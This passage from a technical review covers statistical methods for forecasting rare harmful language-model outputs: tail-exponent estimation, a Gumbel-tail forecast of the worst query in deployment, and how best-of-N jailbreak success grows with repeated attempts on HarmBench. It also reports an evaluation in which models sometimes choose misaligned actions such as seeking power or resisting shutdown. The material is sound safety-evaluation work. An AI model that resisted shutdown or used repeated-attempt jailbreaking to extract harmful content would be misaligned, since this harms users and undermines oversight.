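2. Test the fit. Generate a few thousand artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above u and resemble the real data below it. Fit each one afresh, including its threshold. The p-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger gap than the real data. If it is 0.1 or less, rule out the power law.
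3. Compare rivals. Calculate how probable the data are under the fitted power law and under an alternative such as the log-normal, and take the logarithm of the ratio. Its sign indicates the better fit, but only if it is too far from zero to be a chance fluctuation. Otherwise the data cannot decide.

A high p-value in the goodness-of-fit test favours a power law but does not establish one. With samples of 100 or fewer, data drawn from log-normal and exponential distributions usually passed the test too. Comparing the power law with rival distributions better reflects the uncertainty in small samples because the result can be "undecided". In simulations with moderate sample sizes, allowing that result cut the rate of wrong verdicts from uncomfortably high to a few per thousand.

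As rules of thumb, Clauset and colleagues recommend at least 50 values to estimate α and about 1,000 in the tail to locate the threshold. In the running example, getting 1,000 queries above 10⁻⁴ would take a test of about 100,000 queries, each sampled often enough to measure probabilities that small. Because p(x) cannot exceed 1, a goodness-of-fit test is certain to reject a pure power law if the sample is large enough. It is more useful to compare the pure power law with one that has a ceiling or cutoff, for which Clauset and colleagues give a modified test.

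They applied the procedure to 24 real data sets that people had conjectured to follow power laws, from word counts to the severity of wars. Some were consistent with a power law and others were not. They also warn that curves that fit the data equally well can differ enormously beyond the range of the data.

### Zhou's five checks

Zhou's study of toxicity scores, introduced earlier for its results on the logit scale, is the most direct test of these methods on language models. Zhou asked whether ξ adds anything to simpler measures. Can two models have the same average toxicity, and the same average over their worst tenth of outputs, but different tail shapes? To guard against finding such a pair by accident, Zhou fixed five checks before the full run:

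- The two models' average scores are equivalent. The whole 95% interval for the difference must lie within 0.10 of zero on the logit scale.
- Their averages over the worst tenth are equivalent in the same sense, to within 0.20.
- Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
- A standard goodness-of-fit test (Anderson–Darling) does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
- Moving the threshold by two percentage points changes each estimate of ξ by less than 0.05.

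A pair that passes must then have 95% intervals for ξ that do not overlap, and estimates more than 0.10 apart.

The minimum sample follows from the standard error (1 + ξ)/√k. For two models with k exceedances each, an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level requires

k ≥ 15.7 · (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

With ξ near zero and Δ = 0.10, this gives 1,570 exceedances per model. If the threshold is the top 5% of scores, that takes 31,400 prompts, slightly more than the 30,000 Zhou ran. The required number of exceedances quadruples if Δ is halved or 1 + ξ is doubled. With ξ = 2, as in the running example, a difference of 0.10 would take about 14,000 exceedances.

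A pilot run by Zhou shows that having fewer exceedances can produce a misleading difference between estimates. Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy whose inputs carried random noise. In the pilot, 2,000 prompts left 100 exceedances for each model, and the estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28. On 30,000 prompts, they were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot had passed the goodness-of-fit test. But with 100 exceedances and ξ around 0.8, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.25 for the difference, nearly as large as the difference itself. The pilot's two confidence intervals also overlapped widely, which gave little reason to believe the effect.

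Those fits used raw scores. To compare the four models, Zhou switched to the logit scale, where the apparent heavy tails disappear, and tested all six pairs at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. One of these 30 comparisons passed every check except stability. The results at the top 3% alone would have suggested a real difference between Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, because their estimates differed by 0.139 and their intervals did not overlap. But Qwen's estimate moved by more than 0.05 when the threshold changed, and its standard deviation across a wider scan of thresholds was 0.17.

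Zhou concludes that tail shape did not separate these models. This conclusion depends on a single pair of models, the only pair equivalent on both averages. At the top 1%, the threshold Zhou uses to decide this, their tail-shape estimates differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and the intervals overlapped.

That is weak evidence that no difference exists, as Zhou acknowledges. It is even weaker because the top 1% of 30,000 scores is only 300, below Zhou's own minimum of 500. By the formula above, with 300 exceedances per model, a difference must be about 0.23 or larger to have an 80% chance of being detected. The stability check also can't be run as written at the top 1%, because no threshold lies two percentage points above it. Zhou originally planned to report raw scores at the top 5%, and discloses choosing the final threshold after seeing the data.

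Zhou also tested the rules on artificial data with known tails. With 1,500 exceedances per sample, the rules detected a true difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time. They detected a true difference of exactly 0.10 at most 46% of the time, because about half of the estimates fell below the required gap. When there was no difference, the rules reported one in at most 4% of trials. To detect a difference of 0.10 reliably, a study therefore needs a lower required gap and more than 1,570 exceedances.

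### A score with no ceiling

The toxicity scores failed partly because they had an upper limit, so Zhou rescored the same outputs with a measure that has none. The new score was the average improbability of an output's tokens under Qwen2.5-3B. The generalized Pareto distribution fitted these scores even worse, and the goodness-of-fit test rejected it at every threshold tried, for all four models and for the noisy copy of Qwen.

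The failure arose because the highest-scoring outputs were odd in several unrelated ways. They included a fragment of JavaScript, a stray end marker and some unnatural formatting instructions. A single smooth tail does not describe such a mixture, and changing the scale would not help. Harmful outputs could well have the same problem if the worst scores come from a few separate faults in a model, each with its own pattern.

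Zhou's evidence comes from one set of prompts, two scoring methods and four models of modest size. Neither scoring method produced a real difference in tail shape that passed the checks, so nobody yet knows whether the protocol would detect one outside simulations. Zhou also admits that an analyst could produce a spurious positive result by repeating the same reasonable-looking adjustments, first to the scale and then to the threshold. The study measured the severity of single outputs, not how p(x) varies from query to query.

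### Letting the data choose the threshold

Recent theory offers some help in choosing k. Lederer and colleagues start with a small number of exceedances and increase it by about 10% at a time, comparing each new Hill estimate with all the earlier ones. They stop when the new estimate differs from an earlier one by more than chance would produce, since that is a sign of bias. For an exact power law, the size of the chance differences is known for every k, so the rule needs no separate estimate of the bias.

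One proven bound on the error of a tail exponent estimated from a finite sample holds for any tail that approaches a power law, however slowly. It is roughly three times the bound for an analyst who knew in advance where bias begins to outweigh noise. Most earlier guarantees relied on assumptions about how quickly the tail approaches a power law, which an analyst can rarely check.

The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, where the analyst chooses δ. Lederer and colleagues recommend δ = 0.9 because smaller values often make the rule stop too late, but at that setting the theorem guarantees the bound with a probability of only 10%. The evidence for the rule therefore comes mainly from simulations. With samples of 10,000, it did better than two older methods on badly behaved distributions and about as well on ordinary ones, but one of the older methods did best on distributions that quickly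 become power laws. Both the guarantee and the simulations assume independent observations.

### Why overestimating α is the dangerous error

Underestimating α makes extreme events look too common, so a developer who believes the estimate will take unnecessary precautions, while overestimating α makes them look too rare. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) calculates the error from overestimating α. If the estimate is (1 + θ)α instead of α, the extrapolated probability at x times the threshold is too small by a factor of x^(θα), which grows without limit as x grows.

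Because p(x) cannot exceed 1, the error from extrapolating with a wrong exponent is limited. From a threshold of 0.0025, the extrapolation can extend to at most 400 times the threshold. If the true α is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.75, the extrapolated share is too low by a factor of 3.2 at 100 times the threshold and 4.5 at 400 times. From a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the same error in α could make the share too low by a factor of about 32.

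An ordinary Hill estimate gives no protection against this. With five exceedances from an exact power law, it is too high 56% of the time. Gösgens and colleagues therefore shrink it on purpose, multiplying by 1 − θ. For an exact power law, the chance that the reduced estimate still exceeds the true α is at most about

e^(−k·f(θ)), where f(θ) = −θ − ln(1 − θ)

Halving the estimate (θ = 0.5) gives f = 0.193, so 36 exceedances bring the chance of an overestimate below 1 in 1,000. Reducing it by a fifth gives f = 0.023, which requires about 300 exceedances. With the five values above, halving lowers α̂ from 0.48 to 0.24 and cuts the true chance of an overestimate from 56% to 11%. It also raises the extrapolated share of exceedances above 0.25 from 11% to 33%.

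This protection comes with a deliberate bias that more data will not remove unless the analyst also lets θ shrink. Gösgens and colleagues prove that, among estimators that use the same k largest values and do not depend on the units of measurement, none achieves the same protection with less bias. They leave open how to choose k, and their results assume independent data. For tails that only approach a power law, the formula describes how quickly the chance falls as k grows but does not give a firm limit for a particular sample.

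They also show why no firm limit could cover every such tail. If everything beyond some very distant point in any distribution is replaced with a power law of much smaller α, a sample of ordinary size will almost never contain a value from beyond that point, so it will look the same as before. An estimator guaranteed not to exceed the true α in all such cases would have to return values near zero for every data set. Any useful estimate of α therefore depends on assuming that the tail keeps its shape beyond the largest values in the sample, which cannot be tested with the sample itself.

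## Can a small test forecast the worst query in a large deployment?

A deployment far larger than the test will probably include worse queries than any in the test. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues published a method for forecasting how much worse the worst query will be. Like the methods in the previous section, it extends a fitted tail beyond the data, but it uses a scale on which no forecast can exceed 1.

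### From ten scores to a forecast

The goal is to estimate Q(n), the value of p(x) that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues use Q(n) as their forecast of the largest p(x) among n queries. The tester estimates it in five steps from m test queries, where m is much smaller than n.

1. Measure p(x) for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)).
3. Rank the scores and give the i-th highest a survival value of i/(m + 1). The highest of 1,000 scores then counts as the level that one query in 1,001 exceeds.
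4. Fit a straight line by least squares to the ten highest scores: ln S(ψ) = g − hψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score there and convert it back to a probability.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out the ranking rule in step 3 from one of the original plots, because the original text does not state it. Like Jones and colleagues, they call the whole procedure the *Gumbel-tail method*.

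Setting S = 1/n in the fitted line gives −ln n = g − hψ, so the forecast score is (ln n + g)/h. (The original paper prints this step with the sign of the intercept reversed, while Schwarzer and Niekum's version has it right.) Undoing the outer logarithm gives −ln p = e^(−ψ), and therefore

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−1/h), where C = e^(−g/h)

This is a power law between n and −ln Q(n), the negative logarithm of the quantile. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor, which is less than 1. This differs from the power-law tails discussed earlier, where the share of queries above τ falls as a power of τ.

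The double logarithm keeps the forecasts below 1. As p rises from 0 to 1, −ln p falls from infinity to 0, so the score ψ = −ln(−ln p) rises from minus infinity to plus infinity. A p of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, a p of 0.5 has 0.37 and a p of 0.99 has 4.60. However far the line extends, every score on it converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, given by e^(−e^(−ψ)).

### A forecast for the running example

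The ten highest of 1,000 scores roughly span Q(100) to Q(1,000). In the running example, the exact values of these quantiles are 0.000098 and 0.00827. A line through these two points gives the forecast the method would make without sampling noise.

From n = 100 to n = 1,000, −ln Q(n) falls from 9.23 to 4.80, a factor of 0.52. Applying the same factor for two more tenfold steps gives 1.29, so the forecast of Q(n) for 100,000 queries is e^(−1.29), or about 0.27. The table compares this forecast with the true values and with a straight-line forecast on ordinary logarithmic axes, which multiplies Q(n) by 84 at each tenfold step.

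| Queries, n | True Q(n) | Gumbel-tail forecast | Plain log-log forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 59 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 0.51 | about 5,000 |

The plain line soon gives impossible probabilities. The Gumbel-tail forecast gives valid probabilities, but they are too low because the true curve bends upwards. The score of Q(n) rises by 0.65 between n = 100 and n = 1,000, then by 1.24, 1.98 and 2.26 over the next three tenfold steps, approaching a limit of 2.30. The running example therefore eventually satisfies the method's assumption, because its scores have an exponential tail with h = 1. But a test of 1,000 queries covers only the part of the curve where h is about 3.5.

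The forecast for the worst query is three times too low, but the error is larger if the tester wants to know how common dangerous queries are. The same line predicts that p(x) exceeds 0.5 for one query in 900,000. The true figure is one in 24,000, which is 37 times higher.

The method can also forecast too high a value. Suppose the running example's highest p(x) were 0.1 instead of 1, a change that most tests of 1,000 queries could not detect. The line would then forecast 0.20 for 100,000 queries, twice the highest value possible. A ceiling on p(x) below 1 also puts a ceiling on the score, and a straight line eventually rises above it.

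### Why should the line be straight?

Jones and colleagues start from the theorem that suitably rescaled maxima approach one of three families, and assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family. A Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β has the survival function

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

When ψ is large, e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is approximately ε for a tiny ε. So ln S(ψ) is approximately (μ − ψ)/β, which is linear in ψ.

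Jones and colleagues chose this family partly by analogy with the training of language models. The logarithm of a model's average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it, and the loss is itself the negative logarithm of a probability. They suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the worst resembles taking more optimisation steps, so −ln(−ln p) for the worst query might rise linearly with ln n.

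The analogy is weak because training changes a model in response to its errors, whereas independent draws do not affect one another. Jones and colleagues offer it only as intuition, and the Gumbel family covers many distributions that do not follow this exact relationship. That breadth is a problem for the extrapolation because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, the family also includes the bell curve, whose log survival function keeps bending. Membership in the family ensures only that the line is nearly straight over a short enough stretch far into the tail, which may not extend from one query in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

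The evidence for the method must therefore come from its forecasts.

### Nineteen dangerous topics

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with ten chemical and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each topic, each sampled independently from the same instructions. The researchers removed queries that already contained a key term from the answer. They divided the rest into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

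Measuring p(x) by sampling would have taken a lot of compute, so most of the experiments used a substitute, the probability that the model produces one particular harmful sentence. This can be computed exactly in a single pass through the model. To estimate the fraction of queries that are dangerous, the experiments used the probability of a key term within that sentence, which is usually higher than the probability of the whole sentence. Neither substitute is the full probability of harm for a query, because a model can give the same information in other words.

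The log-normal method, included for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the test scores and extrapolates from it. The table gives the mean error of each method in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Experiment and target | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: largest p(x) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: fraction of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
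| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misuse, by repeated sampling: largest p(x) | 0.17 | could not be fitted |
| Misaligned choices: largest p(x) | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: fraction above 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the largest p(x) were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. The method was often useful but occasionally very wrong, and a developer with one test would not know whether its forecast was one of the very wrong ones.

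Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the Gumbel-tail error by 0.68 but the log-normal error by only 0.08. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. According to the appendix, both methods got worse as the deployment grew, but its figures do not show this for the Gumbel-tail method. With 1,000 test queries, that method's mean error was 1.29 for deployments of 10,000 and 1.21 for 90,000. Each topic and model supplies at most one deployment set of 90,000, so these averages are too noisy to show how the error changes as the deployment grows.

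The comparison with the log-normal method supports fitting the highest scores rather than all of them. It does not test the Gumbel family against the other two, because both methods assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail. The log-normal method assumes this by fitting a bell curve, which has such a tail.

### Forecasts of the other targets

To forecast the fraction of queries with p(x) above τ, the tester finds the n at which the line reaches τ and reports 1/n. Jones and colleagues did this for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, but only where the true fraction was below 1/m, so that a test of m queries would contain fewer than one such query on average. As tests grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the Gumbel-tail error fell from 0.84 to 0.76, while the log-normal error rose from 3.31 to 4.04. The log-normal error may have risen partly because the 1/m cutoff leaves only rarer behaviour to forecast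 from a larger test.

They repeated this forecast with 1,000 random test sets for each topic. Averaging the forecasts on a logarithmic scale before comparing them with the true values halved the Gumbel-tail error, to about 0.4. Much of the error therefore came from the random choice of test queries, and a developer who runs only one test cannot average it out.

The chance of at least one harmful output depends on ordinary queries as well as the worst one. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance by simulation, drawing a random p(x) for each deployment query. They drew the common values from the test results and the rarest 1/m from the fitted line. Their deployments had up to 500,000 queries, but they had at most 100,000 distinct queries per topic, so the larger deployments reused some. They acknowledge that this makes the "true" risk slightly too low in those cases.

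They also tested the forecasts on a practical decision, whether to spend a fixed red-teaming budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options' worst queries differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

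### Forecasts from sampled outputs

In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers measured p(x) by repeated sampling, as most testers would have to. They drew 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries, or 500 per query where fewer than ten queries had produced a harmful output. They counted an output as harmful if it contained the key term anywhere.

The mean error for the largest p(x) was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 for simply reporting the highest p(x) in the test. The 0.17 is not comparable with the 1.7 in the main experiment, because the deployments here were smaller, with at most 10,000 queries, and the largest p(x) was often high. When the forecast and the true value are both close to 1, the forecast can't be far wrong in powers of ten.

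The paper gives two values for the mean absolute error in this experiment, 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix. The appendix value is more likely to be right, because the appendix also reports that the error "only increases slightly", to 0.16, in the cases where p(x) stayed below 0.5 in the test and exceeded 0.5 in deployment. An error of 0.16 would be a decrease from 0.172. The main text may have repeated the value of the logarithmic error, which is 0.17 in both places.

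In 75% of those same cases, the method forecast a value above 0.5. This is the share of real problems it caught, and it should be read alongside a false-alarm rate, because a method that always forecast a value above 0.5 would catch every problem.

The method is hard to use on rare harms when p(x) is estimated by sampling. In the running example, sampling 100 outputs for each of 1,000 queries produces a harmful output for fewer than two queries on average. The other queries have a measured p(x) of zero and so no finite score, which leaves fewer than the ten points needed for the fit. The tenth-highest true p(x) is about 0.0001, and measuring it would take well over 10,000 outputs from that query.

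Jones and colleagues suggest sampling fewer outputs by dropping queries that are clearly not among the ten worst. Angell and colleagues propose using importance sampling to get more precise values of p(x). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes its own estimator for the same purpose. Better measurements would remove the noise in each score, but the forecast would still depend on which queries happened to be in the test.

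### Misaligned choices

In the last experiment, which involved no attackers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers measured how each prompt changed the model's answers to 107 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as seeking power or resisting a shutdown. Here p(x) is the probability that the model chooses the misaligned action.

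The mean absolute error for the largest p(x) was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller on questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed p(x) above 0.5, which is where a forecast matters most. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers combined answers over sets of ten questions, the log-normal method had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.06 against 0.07. They also caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in more open situations.

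### Which way do the errors go?

Underestimating p(x), like overestimating α, is the more dangerous error. In the main misuse experiment, the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the largest p(x) 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues compare these rates with the 50% they expect from an unbiased method.

A perfect forecast of Q(n) would fall below the observed maximum about 63% of the time, not 50%, because the largest of n independent values exceeds Q(n) with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The log-normal method's 72% therefore shows a weaker tendency to forecast too low than a comparison with 50% suggests, and the Gumbel-tail method's tendency to forecast too high is stronger.

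Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this tendency to the ranking rule. For scores with an exactly exponential tail and h = 1, the highest of 1,000 exceeds the tenth-highest by 2.83 on average, but the rule places their log survival values only ln 10, or 2.30, apart. The fitted score therefore tends to rise too quickly as queries become rarer, and the forecast is too high even when the method's assumption is exactly true. Other ranking rules remove this bias, which is a poor safety margin because its size depends on the number of points, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail.

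### Ten points and one generator

The published forecasts have no confidence intervals, and Jones and colleagues list adding them as future work. Suppose the tail is exactly exponential on the score scale and the tester uses the most precise estimate of its slope from ten points, which has a relative standard error of 1/√10, or 32%. If the tenth-highest score stays fixed, the 95% interval for the running example's forecast runs from about 0.01 to 0.68. Even this wide interval excludes the true value of 0.83, because it accounts for noise but not for the bend in the curve.

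Ten points are also too few to show whether the Gumbel family is the right one. With ten exceedances, the formula Zhou uses gives a standard error of about 0.32 for the tail shape ξ when ξ is zero. A 95% interval would then run from about −0.6 to 0.6, which includes all three families.

The researchers used the same generator for test and deployment queries to isolate the effect of scale. This also makes forecasting easier than it would be after release, because queries from one set of instructions may vary smoothly in how dangerous they are, while real users send many different kinds. Pernice and Aranguri, who study rare harmful outputs from a fixed prompt, comment that the power law may describe how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than the model's outputs.

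The method can fail completely when a kind of query is too rare to appear in the test. The patchy model from the first section has p(x) = 0.5 for one query in 5,000 and zero for the rest. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of missing all the bad ones, in which case every score is minus infinity. If the ordinary queries had small positive values instead, the scores would fit a line well and the forecast would be low, even though a deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about 20 bad ones. This can happen even when the test and the deployment draw from the same mix of queries. A change in the mix after release can add further error.

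Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast for a deployment of 2,050 prompts that was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose that example to show a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts had larger underestimates.

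These results are the best evidence against relying on the method's tendency to forecast too high. They come from one dataset and a narrow kind of harm, so they do not show that forecasts will be too low for every mixture of real queries. To improve the forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until its tail is easier to forecast. On the WildChat prompts, this cut the squared error to about a third while changing the model very little. An outside tester who cannot retrain the model does not have this option.

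### Forecasting without a fitted curve

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst of n unseen queries, but without fitting a curve. They measure the share of test queries with p(x) above τ, Ŝ(τ), and use it in place of S(τ) in the formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − S(τ))ⁿ. This requires no assumption about the tail's shape, though the queries must still be independent. However, if τ is above the highest p(x) in the test, Ŝ(τ) is zero, so the forecast is zero for any number of queries. In the running example, 81% of 1,000-query tests have no query with p(x) above 0.1. The forecast from any of those tests would be a zero chance of such a query in a deployment of 100,000, even though one is almost certain to appear.

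Angell and colleagues tried the method on the 7,725 rewrites described earlier, 25 for each of 309 harmful requests. They used a random 30% of the rewrites to forecast the worst of the other 70%, and the plotted forecasts matched the results well at different thresholds. But the 70% was only 2.3 times the size of the test set, while Jones and colleagues used deployments 10 to 900 times larger than their tests.

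Even this short extrapolation is uncertain near the top of the range. If exactly one of the roughly 2,300 test rewrites exceeds τ, the formula gives a 90% chance that at least one of the other 5,400 will. If the rewrites are treated as independent, the exact 95% interval for a count of one implies a chance anywhere from about 6% to nearly 100%.

The random split also makes forecasting easier. The chance that all 25 rewrites of a given request land in the deployment set is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500, so nearly every request in the deployment set also has rewrites in the test set, about seven or eight on average. The experiment shows that the method can forecast the risk from new wordings of familiar requests. This is useful because rewording can change p(x) a lot, and it is the right test for a deployment where users keep asking for the same things. It provides much weaker evidence about requests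 the tester has never tried. A test of those would need to put all 25 rewrites of a request in the same set, with about 93 requests in the test set and 216 in the deployment set.

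## How does the risk grow when the same request is tried many times?

A model that refuses a request may still give a harmful answer if the user sends it again. Here a tester makes N independent attempts at each of a set of harmful requests, whereas the previous section's forecasts concerned the worst of many different queries. The *success rate at N attempts* is the share of requests for which at least one attempt draws a harmful output, and the *unbroken share* is the share for which none does. If each attempt changes the request slightly at random, p(x) is the probability of a harmful output averaged over those changes.

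The chance that all N attempts at one request fail, (1 − p(x))^N, falls exponentially with N, but the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts often falls only as a power of N. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found this power law for mathematics problems, and Hughes and colleagues found it for harmful requests. Both groups measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, which almost equals the unbroken share when the success rate is close to 1.

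Schaeffer and colleagues plotted every item separately in both data sets: Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems, and attempts at 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. The curves for individual items fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, so the power law had to come from averaging across items.

### How exponentials average to a power law

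As an earlier section explained, the requests with the smallest p(x) are responsible. A Beta distribution allows an exact calculation. Near zero, the density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to p^(a−1), so a is the exponent that matters here (the earlier section called it b). The unbroken share is the beta-binomial chance that N outputs are all harmless, which the report gave earlier as a product and which can also be written as

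U(N) = Γ(a + b) · Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b) · Γ(a + b + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. As N grows, Γ(b + N)/Γ(a + b + N) approaches N^(−a), so

U(N) ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · N^(−a)

Easy requests tend to succeed early, so the ones that remain are harder on average. By Bayes' rule, p(x) among the requests that have not succeeded after N attempts follows a Beta(a, b + N) distribution, with mean a/(a + b + N). The next attempt therefore succeeds for about a/N of them. This fraction shrinks as N grows, whereas an exponential decline in the remaining requests would require it to stay constant.

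The table shows the case a = 0.5 and b = 1, where the average p(x) is 1/3.

| Attempts, N | Unbroken share, exact | Power-law approximation | If every request had p(x) = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| 10 | 27% | 28% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 8.9% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 2.8% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | 0.89% | practically 0 |

Each hundredfold increase in attempts eventually cuts the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful output by a factor of ten. For the requests that remain after 10,000 attempts each, the average p(x), the chance of a harmful output on a single attempt, is about 1 in 20,000.

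If p(x) has a lower limit above zero, the power law at large N disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why the unbroken share for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power of N. Every request succeeded at least once within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

### Early growth depends on the high values of p(x)

While most queries have not yet produced a harmful output, the curve depends on the queries with the highest p(x). After N attempts, a query has probably produced a harmful output if its p(x) is well above 1/N, but probably not if it is well below. The share of queries with at least one harmful output therefore grows roughly as S(1/N), the share with p(x) above 1/N.

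In the running example, S is close to a power law with α = 0.5, so the share should grow about tenfold for every hundredfold increase in attempts. It rises from 0.01% at one attempt to about 0.17% at 100 and 1.8% at 10,000. The example uses ordinary queries rather than harmful requests, but the arithmetic is the same. If the same risk were spread evenly across queries, the figures would be 0.01%, 1% and 63%. A heavy upper tail makes repeated attempts less productive on average, because most of them go to queries that almost never produce harm.

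In the running example, the share of unbroken queries does not follow a power law at very large numbers of attempts, because the lowest p(x) is 10⁻⁸. About 9% of queries are still unbroken after 100 million attempts each, but only about 2 in a million are still unbroken after a billion attempts each.

### Two ways to extend the curve

The usual way to forecast the success rate at a larger N is to plot the logarithm of −ln(success rate) against the logarithm of N, fit a straight line by least squares and extend it. The alternative is to fit a distribution to p(x) and use it to calculate the success rate at any N.

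Both can be very inaccurate when the data cover only the early part of the curve. The next table extrapolates the running example from its exact values at 1 and 100 attempts, using a straight line through those two points and the Beta distribution that matches both (a = 0.00055, b = 5.5).

| Attempts per query | True share with a harmful output | Straight line | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.42% |
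| 1,000,000 | 17% | 4.6% | 0.67% |
| 100,000,000 | 91% | 12% | 0.92% |

The Beta forecast is worse here because no Beta distribution matches the running example's shape between 10⁻⁸ and 1. Fitting a distribution helps only if its family roughly matches the true distribution in the range of p(x) that the extra attempts will reach.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue for fitting the distribution first. A tester who makes 100 attempts per request cannot measure any p(x) below about 0.01, but knows how many requests had no successes. Their method divides the range of p(x) into intervals of 0.01 and chooses the distribution that best fits the number of requests in every interval, including the lowest. They use scaled distributions whose upper limit can be well below 1, because the highest success probability in most of their data was around 0.01 or 0.1.

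On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight line's. The straight line needed 100 to 10,000 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. This saving could not be confirmed on the real data because the true exponent is unknown, so the two methods could only be compared with each other. With all the samples included, they agreed closely on the mathematics problems and less closely on the harmful requests.

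### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested such forecasts on real outputs. They assumed that p(x) follows a Beta distribution and chose the a and b that make the observed numbers of successes most probable under the beta-binomial model described earlier. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that its p(x) is low, not that it is zero.

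Their preferred forecast uses only a from this fit. It starts from the unbroken share measured at n attempts and shrinks it:

U(N) ≈ U(n) · (n/N)^a

In the Beta(0.5, 1) case, the share of requests that have produced no harmful output is 8.8% after 100 attempts and 8.8% × 0.1^0.5, or 2.8%, after 1,000. Extrapolating from a measured share means the formula doesn't need b, the second Beta parameter. It also corrects part of the error if the true distribution is not quite a Beta.

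The test used the same 159 HarmBench requests with three ways of varying the attempts, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. For each combination, Feng and colleagues collected 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rate at 1,000 attempts. They then forecast that rate from 100 attempts per request, drawn at random from the 10,000. Each forecast needed 15,900 attempts, a tenth of what a single direct trial of 1,000 attempts per request would take.

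The Beta forecast had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points. A naive calculation that treats each request's observed success rate as its exact p(x) had an error of 12.04 points. Its forecasts are too low because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. In one case the true rate was 75.2%, the Beta forecast 74.3% and the naive forecast 63.4%. The paper's text also gives average errors of 1.25 and 1.8 points for the same budgets, but the Beta forecast is much more accurate than the naive one on any of these figures. The comparison does not show whether the Beta forecast is more accurate than a straight line.

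When most requests have already succeeded, a large relative error in the forecast failure rate can look small in percentage points. In one combination, the true success rate was 99.97% and the forecast was 99.71%. The error was only 0.26 points, but the forecast failure rate of 0.29% was about ten times the true rate of 0.03%. The largest error was 6 points, with a true success rate of 88.6% and a forecast of 82.5%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate but do not establish its cause.

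More attempts per request reduced the error, from 2.3 points with 50 to 1.3 with 200. Using fewer requests increased it, from 1.7 points with all 159 to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. With about 800 attempts in total, 80 requests tried ten times each gave an error of 3.0 points. Forty requests tried 20 times gave 3.5, and 159 requests tried five times gave 3.4. (The paper labels this budget as 8,000, but 80 × 10 is 800.)

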